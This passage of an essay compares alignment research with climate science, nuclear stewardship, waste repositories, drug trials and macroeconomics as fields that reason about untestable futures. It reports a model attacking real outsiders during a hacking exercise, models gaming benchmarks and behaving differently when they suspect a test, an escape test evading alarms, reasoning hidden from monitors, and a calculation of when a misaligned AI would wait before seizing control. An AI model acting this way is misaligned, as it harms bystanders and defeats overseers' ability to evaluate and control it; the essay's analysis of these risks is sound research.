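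| Simulations | *Model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave |
| Ensembles of models | The same result in several families of models |
| Past projections | Forecasts of a system's behaviour, scored after its release |
| Ancient climates | Failures that arise in today's systems without anyone planting them |

### Physical law and theories of agents

Before anyone ran a simulation, climate scientists had an equation for warming, derived from conservation of energy, and laboratory measurements to put into it. An equally useful theory for alignment would predict a system's goals, or at least the concepts it uses, from how its developers trained it.

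*The Plan*, a 2025 update on one programme of theoretical research, tries to explain why different minds might form the same concepts. If an AI's concept of harm matched ours, developers could use it to specify what the AI should avoid. *The Plan* says one could reasonably argue that *natural latents* are the only rigorous starting point for this problem so far.

A latent is something we do not observe directly but that explains what we do observe. Suppose someone flips a bent coin 20,000 times, and call the first half of the results X₁ and the second half X₂. The coin's bias, Λ, is a natural latent because it meets two conditions. Once we know the bias, the first half tells us nothing more about the second:

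P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

And either half is enough by itself to work out the bias, with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

Suppose another mind explains the same flips with a different variable, M, which also makes the two halves independent. Given M, we could still work out Λ from either X₁ or X₂ alone. But since X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, they can both determine Λ only if M already does. M must therefore contain the information in Λ, so the two minds share the concept of the coin's bias even if they think about coins very differently.

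This is a theorem, with an approximate version for cases like the coin, where each half only nearly determines the bias. But it applies only where a natural latent exists, and it does not establish that harm is a natural latent or that a system with the concept of harm will care about it. *The Plan* describes the search for the next step as wide open. Arrhenius could calculate a temperature in 1896, but a developer cannot yet use this theory to calculate any number to check against a trained system.

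Theories of learning do offer numbers, in the form of *scaling laws*. These are curves fitted to past training runs, in which a model's error at predicting text falls as a power of the computing used:

error ∝ C^(−α)

If α is 0.05, ten times as much computing reduces the error by about 11%. Such a curve is more like Hausfather's extrapolation of the temperature trend than a law of physics. It also describes only average error, and models with the same average error can differ in how often their answers are deceptive.

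Climate scientists can reject a model that creates energy from nothing, whatever else it gets right. Alignment researchers have no comparable check, which makes this the weakest of the five pairs. None of their theories rules out a trained network having a particular set of goals.

### Simulations and model organisms

To make a model organism, researchers train an ordinary language model to misbehave in a way they have chosen. Because they know the behaviour is there, they can test whether their tools find it. Many of these tools come from *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a network.

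In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 model organisms released by another group. Each followed a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car with certain features. The original developers had trained them on examples of the desired answers. The average organism, measured against the model it started from, scored 85.7% on general conversation but only 46.7% on how natural its written reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues then retrained all 80 on pairs of better and worse answers, which undid much of the damage.

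The damage also mattered for the tools. One of the nine tested, the logit lens, translates a network's internal activity into the words it most resembles. Changes in the organisms' general condition accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much this tool's accuracy changed. Its accuracy improved most on the organisms whose general abilities had recovered most.

Tuning causes a similar problem in climate models. The original CESM2 matched twentieth-century warming, and its faulty clouds became apparent only when it was used to simulate the ice age. Two organisms can likewise show a planted behaviour equally often and differ in almost everything else. In one pair that Wang and colleagues describe, both organisms stated false facts about baking about 71% of the time, but one began repeating itself when asked an ordinary question. They list eleven earlier projects that built organisms.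 All reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully reported how well the organism could still hold a conversation.

Their remedy is to blend the trained organism with the original model. If W₀ stands for the original's adjustable numbers and W₁ for the organism's, the blend is

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

With q at 0.7, every number moves 70% of the way from the original to the organism. A lower q repairs more of the damage but weakens the planted behaviour, so researchers have to choose a compromise.

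Model organisms differ from climate simulations in where the behaviour comes from. A climate model produces warming because its equations represent some of the processes that warm the planet, whereas a model organism misbehaves because researchers trained it to. A future system would have to acquire the behaviour some other way. A closer counterpart is the collapse of the Atlantic overturning simulated by van Westen and colleagues. They added so much fresh water that the simulation showed a collapse was possible but not when a real one might happen. Researchers who build model organisms can likewise record how much artificial steering a model needs before it misbehaves. If it needs very little, there is more reason to expect the same behaviour to arise by accident.

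### Ensembles and families of models

Climate scientists trust a result more when models from different centres agree on it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried something similar with two families of small language models, OLMo and Gemma. They built 61 model organisms, using seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks: false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever military matters came up.

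A model organism that shows its quirk more often is easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk were about equally strong. Most were within six percentage points of a reference version. They then applied four interpretability tools.

How easily a tool found a quirk still depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. The methods that made a quirk easy to find in one family did not consistently do so in the other, and the ranking of methods also changed between quirks and between tools. One fairly consistent pattern was that the tools often had more trouble finding a quirk when the researchers worked it into a stage of the model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards. The tools usually had far more trouble with another 96 models, which had learned a quirk only by imitating the outputs of a model that had it. Earlier successes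 with these tools may therefore be due in good part to the way people usually build organisms.

Similarly, several of the correlations behind emergent constraints disappeared when CMIP6 replaced CMIP5. In both fields, a result from one set of models can turn out to apply only to that set.

Agreement between model families is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be, because language models learn from much of the same text, developers use similar methods, and some models train on the outputs of others. Szablewski and colleagues always gave an imitating model a teacher from the other family, because a model can pick up hidden traits from a teacher that shares its origins. Climate models from centres that share code also have correlated errors, and the same formula describes both cases. If the errors of any two models have a correlation ρ of 0.5, averaging six models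 reduces the typical error by 24%, and averaging 60 reduces it by only 29%.

The two methods match well and share their main weakness. AI researchers can also build dozens of models that differ in one deliberately chosen respect, which climate modellers can rarely do.

### Scored forecasts

Alignment research has no counterpart to the climate projections of 1970, which can be compared with half a century of observations. But some developers now forecast how often a new model will misbehave and check the forecast after release.

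In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers take recent conversations between users and an older model, delete the older model's last answer, and have the new model write one instead. They use the rate of bad answers as a forecast. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they registered forecasts in advance for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as lying about tool use. They also made forecasts for earlier models whose behaviour was already on record, which climate scientists would call hindcasts.

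Across both sets, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour really occurred ten times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, it beat both the company's usual tests with difficult prompts and the assumption that the old model's rates would continue, which is the kind of baseline climate projections also have to beat.

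OpenAI also separated two sources of error, much as Hausfather and colleagues separated a model's response from its assumed emissions. The first is that users may ask the new model different things than they asked the old one, which is like a wrong guess about emissions. The second is that the simulated setting may differ from the real one, for example because a web search returns different results. The researchers isolated the first error by repeating the forecast with conversations people had after release, and the second by simulating a model that was already in use. Most of the large errors came from the simulated setting, which engineers can improve.

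I would call this the closest match in method, but it does little to solve the access problem. OpenAI was forecasting the behavior of a finished model that it could already run, over a few months, with users much like the previous ones. Climate scientists would call that a forecast, closer to predicting next week's weather than the climate in 2100.

Rare failures are also hard to detect. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a run of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. A system that went on to hold a billion conversations would fail that way about 100 times. OpenAI also recommends deliberately trying to provoke such failures, but those attempts are again recognizable as tests.

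### Ancient climates and natural failures

An ice age is useful to climate scientists partly because nobody designed it. Today's AI systems also fail in ways nobody designed, and some researchers call such a failure a *structural proxy* if it seems to have the same cause as a problem they expect later. For example, a chatbot may refuse a dangerous request but answer it when the user adds a string of odd characters, because it learned to refuse only in familiar situations. A future system's good behaviour might also fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations, with much worse results.

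In a serious recent failure, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond a hacking exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. The failure occurred in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 35% for this one exercise.

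Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulations to find out why the model had tried to attack outsiders through software they relied on. In the recreations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

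The incident left a far better record than the sediment and shells that climate scientists use to study the Eocene. The investigators had the model's written reasoning and could rerun the situation with changes, which nobody can do with the Eocene. The incident could also be a proxy for something worse, since a stronger system that reasoned its way around a rule would do more damage.

The Eocene was far warmer than anything projected for 2100, so a climate model that simulates it correctly has been tested on a larger change than the one we are asking about. AI researchers have no equivalent test, because no past system was more capable than the future ones that worry them. When they cite a natural failure in a weaker system, they have to argue that its cause will still operate in a stronger one. Climate scientists had to correct even the ice age evidence for its pattern of cooling, and nobody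 knows the corresponding correction for an AI failure used as a proxy.

### A subject that can notice the test

The climate behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may not. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that considers this possibility may still behave as it otherwise would, so the figure alone does not invalidate the test.

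Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how sensibly six models responded to things like warnings and restrictions during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, although models might be expected to behave better when they suspect a test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and that effect reversed when the description was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed wrongly what a test was about.

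Eight days later, the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reported a model that did react to being told it was in a benchmark. On a task with a tempting way to cheat, peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated about a third as often as the next most honest model on peralice's benchmark of such traps. However, it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it exploited weak grading about as much as the next most honest model did. This was a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

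Suppose a model cheats on 30% of the tasks it thinks are real and 5% of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises half of all tests, evaluators will measure a cheating rate of 17.5%. If its successor recognises 96% of tests but is otherwise identical, they will measure 6%. The developer would seem to have removed about two-thirds of the cheating, although the model would behave no better in real use.

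If the difference between a model's behavior in tests and in real use stayed constant, evaluators could subtract it, as researchers do with a satellite that reads too high. These two studies suggest that the difference can go in either direction and can change from one version to the next. OpenAI has started tracking it directly, which is possible only for models already in use.

Making tests more realistic also helps. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests. But these simulations are realistic because they copy what users already do. No recent user has offered a model a real chance to take control of a data centre, so evaluators who want to know what it would do have to invent the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a simulation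 as important evidence even if the model seemed to think the situation was unreal. Models can think this about real situations too, as Mythos 5 did when real people were involved. Good behaviour in a simulation is harder to interpret.

### Copying, opening and retraining

Alignment researchers can also do many things that climate scientists cannot do with the real climate. AISI ran the same exercise 43 times from the same starting point. Researchers can give one group of identical models an extra sentence and keep another group as a control, which is how peralice measured the effect of a warning. They can read every number inside a network if they have a copy of it. They can retrain it with one thing changed, so they do not have to separate the effects of causes that always rose together, as carbon dioxide and sea temperature did.

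AI developers also learn quickly whether their forecasts were right. OpenAI could score its forecasts within months of a release, and a developer who finds that a method works badly can correct it for the next model.

Developers of most leading models keep the models' internal numbers and their users' conversations secret, so outsiders don't have this access. OpenAI tested how well outsiders would do with a public collection of 100,000 conversations, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still useful, and better than I would have guessed.

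Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. This is one of the best ways to observe a model, but it may also be getting worse. Most models that AISI tested could not solve hard mathematics problems without writing out their steps. Before GPT-6 Astra, the hardest problems that any tested model solved without written steps would take a strong student about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网. If a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor has less to read. The atmosphere does not become harder to observe as it warms, although climate scientists can lose a satellite to a budget cut.

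### Whether future systems will resemble present ones

Experiments on current AI systems are most useful if systems change gradually. Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to safety roughly assumes that they will, and that capability will not jump without a similarly large increase in inputs such as computing power. If so, developers can test a safety method on each generation, notice when it starts to fail, and fix it before the failure becomes dangerous.

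Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect AI to reach a point that earlier tests cannot cover. They argue that every system tested so far was too weak to overpower humanity. The first one strong enough to do so will be in a situation that none of its predecessors faced, and if the safety method fails then, nobody gets to try again. Their argument does not require a sudden leap in ability.

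A little algebra shows how gradual progress could produce such a break. Suppose a system would gain G by seizing control and lose L if it tried and failed, and its chance of success is p. Trying pays on average only if

pG > (1 − p)L, which means p > L/(G + L)

Suppose a misaligned AI would lose four times as much from a failed attempt to act against its developers as it would gain from a successful one. It should then wait until its chance of success exceeds 80%. If that chance is 10%, 40% and 70% in three successive generations, the AI behaves perfectly in each, and its developers record good results. In the next generation the chance is 85%, and it acts. Its behavior changes abruptly although its abilities grew steadily, just as the circulation in Stommel's two-box ocean model can change abruptly while the supply of fresh water rises steadily.

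Someone who believes in continuity can reasonably reply that real systems are unlikely to share one threshold or to calculate so well. Some would try too early and fail, and developers would see such attempts become more common. The Mythos 5 incident looks like such a failure, since the model acted on reasons that proved unsound when examined. Developers can also stage a false opportunity, so that a system believes its chance of success is 85% when it is zero.

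Staging works only on a system that cannot tell it is being tested, so the dispute over continuity depends partly on evaluation awareness. In the early evidence, the changes from one model to the next are not very gradual. In peralice's test, the warning lowered cheating by 4 percentage points in one version of Fable and by 27 in the next. In a simulated escape test by AISI, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. Of the attempts it carried out, 45% succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These comparisons are between finished products. The change may have been smoother across the versions in between, but only the developers could test that.

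Developers could also test the assumption of continuity more directly. Before each release, they could use experiments on the previous generation to predict which safety methods will weaken and by how much, and later publish how accurate the predictions were. A run of accurate predictions would be good evidence about the next step of similar size. Soares and Yudkowsky could accept that evidence and still expect continuity to break, because every system in the record would have been too weak to overpower humanity.

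## Other sciences that reason about what they cannot test

American weapons scientists vouch every year that the country's nuclear weapons would work, although it last tested one in 1992. Engineers who bury nuclear waste have to argue that it will stay in place for up to a million years. In first human trials, doctors give people drugs that only animals have taken, and central banks adopt policies that have never been tried in any economy. Like climate scientists, they all have to reach conclusions about something they cannot try first. Any of their fields might be a better model for alignment research than climate science.

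Six questions help to compare them:

1. Is there secure theory, which researchers can rely on in conditions nobody has observed?
2. Can they test parts of the system separately?
3. How soon can they score a prediction?
4. Does the system react to being studied?
5. Did people design it or find it?
6. Can people undo a failure?

### Nuclear weapons without explosions

The United States began its Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1994. *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* (Prager and Córdova Carrizales, 2026) describes the program as a way to keep the arsenal safe, secure and reliable without detonations. The weapons laboratories simulate explosions, test components, and check their simulations against records of about a thousand earlier nuclear tests.

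The weapons laboratories state their confidence as the ratio of a margin, M, to its uncertainty, U. Suppose the first stage of a weapon has to release at least 7 units of energy to set off the second stage, and the best estimate is that it will release 10. The margin is then 3. If the combined uncertainty is 1.5, M/U is 2 and the weapon passes comfortably. If ageing lowers the expected release to 8.5, M/U falls to 1, and the laboratories have to repair the weapon or reduce the uncertainty.

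Ageing plutonium was a major worry because radioactive decay slowly damages the metal. Officials had expected the plutonium cores to last 45 to 60 years. To speed up the ageing, researchers mixed in plutonium-238, which decays about 275 times as fast as the main isotope in weapons, so a few years in the laboratory caused several decades' worth of damage. They also examined old cores from the stockpile. In 2006 the laboratories concluded that the cores of most weapon types would last at least 100 years, and a panel of independent scientists agreed. The method assumes that fast damage has the same effects as slow damage, although slow damage gives the metal more time to heal. Researchers can check this assumption against the old cores, but only up to the age of those cores.

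The simulations become less reliable as conditions move further from those of the old tests. The National Ignition Facility in California, one of the programme's main experiments, uses lasers to fuse hydrogen. Simulations indicated that the fuel could release more energy than the lasers delivered, and the laboratory aimed to achieve this by 2012. It succeeded in December 2022, when the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15.

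In 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but it was unclear whether he meant explosions (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports experts' view that if America resumed full tests, other countries would too, and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. America's old test records are therefore an advantage, and alignment researchers have nothing like them for very capable systems.

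Most writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons are interested in governance. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works, which mainly discuss arms races, treaties and regulators, not how weapons scientists work without tests. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy and is harder to detect. Hatz replies that the differences are informative too, because they can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

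Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that AI developers would "get there" by adopting safety practices common in other engineering fields. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whose former colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles, disagrees in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Those colleagues knew exactly what a device had to do and in what conditions, and they could predict its performance from its components. One of their instruments worked the first time it entered the sun's outer atmosphere. Nobody could write a similar specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because much of its value would come from doing things its owners had not thought of.

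One reader replied that engineers could at least make AI very reliable at narrow tasks. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry track and still fail in cold rain. Weapons scientists avoid this problem by keeping to designs close to those they have tested. AI developers, however, compete to build systems unlike any before. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* recommends making each step smaller, but says competition would have to ease considerably first.

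### Waste buried for a million years

For the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, American rules limit the yearly radiation dose to someone living nearby to 0.15 millisieverts for the first 10,000 years, and to 1 millisievert after that, up to a million years. Nobody will be able to check whether the repository meets these limits over such long periods, so engineers write a *safety case*, which combines dose calculations with evidence about the site, the design and the management of the work. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, they revise it at each stage of the project, so a government can still reverse its decision before it seals the tunnels.

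Ewing and Grambow (2025) explain in *Final thoughts* that the dose calculations are not predictions. Even the researchers have little confidence that the calculations are realistic, but they can be quite confident that the real dose will be no higher. A regulator needs only this upper bound. Climate scientists cannot rely on an upper bound alone so easily, because planners who build for the worst case everywhere would spend far too much.

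Some of the evidence comes from *natural analogues*, places where a similar process has already happened naturally. In 1972 French analysts noticed that uranium from Oklo in Gabon contained 0.717% of the fissile kind, uranium-235, instead of the usual 0.720%. About two billion years ago, groundwater had allowed a nuclear chain reaction to start in the ore, and it continued on and off for several hundred thousand years. Most of the uranium and plutonium stayed within metres of the reaction site.

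Oklo is weaker evidence than it first appears because much of the iodine and caesium escaped. Ewing and Grambow consider the long-lived forms of such mobile elements the main safety problem for deep repositories. Oklo is also subject to a selection effect, because nobody could find an ore body that had lost its uranium. Engineers have other analogues, including volcanic glass from the ocean floor, which dissolves about as slowly as laboratory experiments on waste glass suggest.

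Ewing and Grambow trust redundancy more than large margins. If the calculated dose is already 100 times below the limit, a new calculation that puts it 10,000 times below does not increase confidence, because the model itself may be wrong. Adding another barrier can increase confidence. Glass may hold nuclear waste for some 100,000 years and clay for millions. Ewing and Grambow also warn against dismissing a bad result about one barrier on the grounds that the others will hold, because that gives up the redundancy.

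Redundant barriers may not be independent, though. If each of three barriers has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If a common cause, such as unexpected water, has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking all three, the total risk is about one in 1,000, however good each barrier is. This matters for a suggestion under Byrnes's post that a data centre full of AIs could be safe even if 0.1% of them were misaligned, because the others would provide redundancy. Copies of one model share its faults, so their failures would be far from independent.

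AI researchers have borrowed the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers write one before a major decision, such as releasing a model, and have an outside party review it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers' versions depart from many of the methods that make safety cases work in other industries. Engineers can set an upper bound on the dose because they know how slowly dissolved substances move through clay, but alignment researchers do not yet know anything comparable about trained networks.

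### The first people to take a drug

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men at a London hospital became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram, and the men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a dose 500 times smaller. Within about 90 minutes, all six became ill as their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory chemicals, and several of their organs failed. They all survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

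A safety margin of 500 protects people who are somewhat more sensitive than monkeys. It did not help here because human T cells reacted in a way the monkeys' cells did not. Researchers later found that the monkeys' version of the most dangerous T cells lacks the receptor the drug binds to.

A different calculation would have given a warning. The share of receptors that a drug occupies is roughly

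C/(C + K)

where C is its concentration in the blood and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. For a man of 70 kilograms, the dose came to 7 milligrams in about 2.8 litres of plasma, or 17 nanomoles per litre. K was about 1.9, so the first dose occupied some 90% of the receptors. A dose about 80 times smaller would have occupied 10%. European regulators have since told companies to consider the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, and to leave time between the first volunteers. In London the infusions had started about ten minutes apart, so all six men had the drug before the first reaction was clear.

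Holden Karnofsky writes in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* that studying today's AI to prepare for much more capable systems is like studying human medicine only on lab mice. He thinks drug developers are better off, because results in cells and animals predict reasonably well what happens at the next stage. But animal results are less predictive than he suggests. According to Asimov Press' *A Shift from Animal Testing*, about 90% of the drugs tested on animals fail in human trials, and in one trial of a hepatitis drug, fialuridine, 5 of 15 patients died of liver failure. Karnofsky's main worry about relying on today's AI is also partly outdated, because when he wrote, hardly any AI system seemed to deceive its supervisors.

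*On Model Organisms* compares the model organisms of alignment research to mice bred to develop a disease. Both can differ from the cases they are meant to represent. A mouse with a single faulty gene may get a tumour while young and healthy, but human cancers vary a great deal and often occur in old people with weak immune systems. According to the essay, AI researchers do have one advantage, because they can repeat something like a developer's real training process, whereas biologists cannot create a new species to study.

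Other writers want to copy drug regulation more than the science. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that drug companies have a strong reason to produce evidence, because they cannot sell a drug until the regulator approves it. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends working towards approval rules for the most capable AI models. The Cato Institute complained in July 2026 that American officials had begun holding models back in much this way, although nobody knew what made a model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. This objection is serious, and drug regulators can answer it better because they can specify in advance what a trial will measure and compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not.

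### Economies that respond to a policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why models that fit the past well could still be a poor guide to government policy. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. If the government changes its policy, they change their behaviour, and the relationships economists measured under the old policy no longer hold.

The standard example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose that

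inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (6 − unemployment)

with everything in per cent, and that people have long expected 1% inflation. An economist who studies this period will find that 4% unemployment goes with 2% inflation, and a government may think that a good bargain. But once it holds unemployment at 4%, people notice and start to expect whatever inflation was last year. Inflation is 2% in the first year, 3% in the second and 11% in the tenth. The economist's original data contained no sign of this, because nobody had yet tried the policy.

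Something similar happened in the United States. In 1969 unemployment averaged 3.5% and inflation 5.5%. By 1975 unemployment had risen to 8.5%, and inflation, which should have fallen, had risen to 9.1%. Oil prices caused part of the rise, so the episode is not a clean test of Lucas's argument. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) makes the wider point that an economic relationship can also break down because of a financial crisis, a new technology or a change in institutions.

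*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) recounts how economists responded by replacing large statistical models with smaller ones that represent what people believe and how they react. If a model describes people's aims correctly, it can in principle predict how they will respond to a policy they have never seen. To do the same, alignment researchers would need to know an AI system's aims, which they are still trying to find out.

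In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, the alignment researchers Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) connect the Lucas critique with Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical relationship tends to break down when someone uses it for control. Karnofsky's essay shows how this could happen in AI training. If developers change their training to discourage deception and then find fewer cases of it, the model may have become more honest or better at deceiving them. The earlier relationship between detected and actual deception may therefore no longer hold.

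### The scores

| Field | Secure theory | Parts testable | Wait for a score | Reacts to study | Designed or found | Failure undoable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate science | Yes, except for clouds | Some | Decades | No | Found | Not for centuries |
| Nuclear weapons | Mostly | Nearly all | Months for parts, no date for the whole | No | Designed | Usually |
| Waste repositories | Mostly | Yes, over years | Longer than anyone will wait | No | Both | Mainly before sealing |
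| First-in-human trials | Little | Yes, in cells and animals | Hours to years | Hardly | Designed drug, found body | Not for the volunteers |
| Macroeconomic policy | Little | Some | Months to years | Yes | Mostly found | Usually, at a cost |
| Alignment of future AI | Little | Yes, on weaker systems | Months for released models, unknown for later ones | Sometimes | Designed, through training | Perhaps not |

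Each of the other fields resembles alignment research more closely than climate science does on at least one criterion, and drug trials do so on most of them. Doctors have little theory that could predict a new drug's effect on the whole body, they rely on weaker substitutes for the outcome they care about, and they get results quickly. Macroeconomics also lacks secure theory, and it is the only one of the five fields whose subject changes its behaviour in response to the people studying it. The atmosphere does not respond to climate projections, although the people who emit carbon dioxide may.

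Nuclear weapons are the closest match to AI in being designed, but they match only partly, because engineers specify every component of a weapon, while AI developers specify a training process and then have to investigate what it produced. Predictions about nuclear waste repositories, like those in climate science, take a long time to check, but repositories are more like AI than the climate is because they are partly designed. They are also the clearest case of people having to approve something before anyone can know whether it works.

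No field matches on all six columns, mainly because of the two that cover whether the subject reacts to being studied and whether a failure can be undone. American policymakers could undo their mistake about inflation. They raised interest rates sharply, and inflation fell from 13.5% in 1980 to 3.2% in 1983, though unemployment reached 10.8% in between. Economists could then study what had gone wrong and revise their models. Climate scientists and repository engineers face failures that people cannot easily reverse, but carbon dioxide and buried waste do not react to being studied. Alignment researchers may face both problems at once, with a system that recognises tests and a failure that nobody can reverse.

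Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as in the laboratory. *AI Testing Should Account for* (2025) uses the case to illustrate how an AI system might behave well only under evaluation. Karnofsky suggests that regulators could catch the company because they could both test cars on real roads and work out how the software cheated. Nobody can safely give an AI system a real chance to take control to see what it does, and researchers can still read only part of what happens inside it.

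Drug trials suggest reducing the danger by limiting how many people the first attempt can harm. If the London hospital had waited a few hours after treating the first man, the other five would probably have escaped injury. An AI developer can likewise start a new system with few users and little access. This works if a failure appears early and stays small, as it would have in London, but not if the system behaves well until it has enough access to do lasting damage. The dispute over continuity therefore matters more for AI than for drugs.
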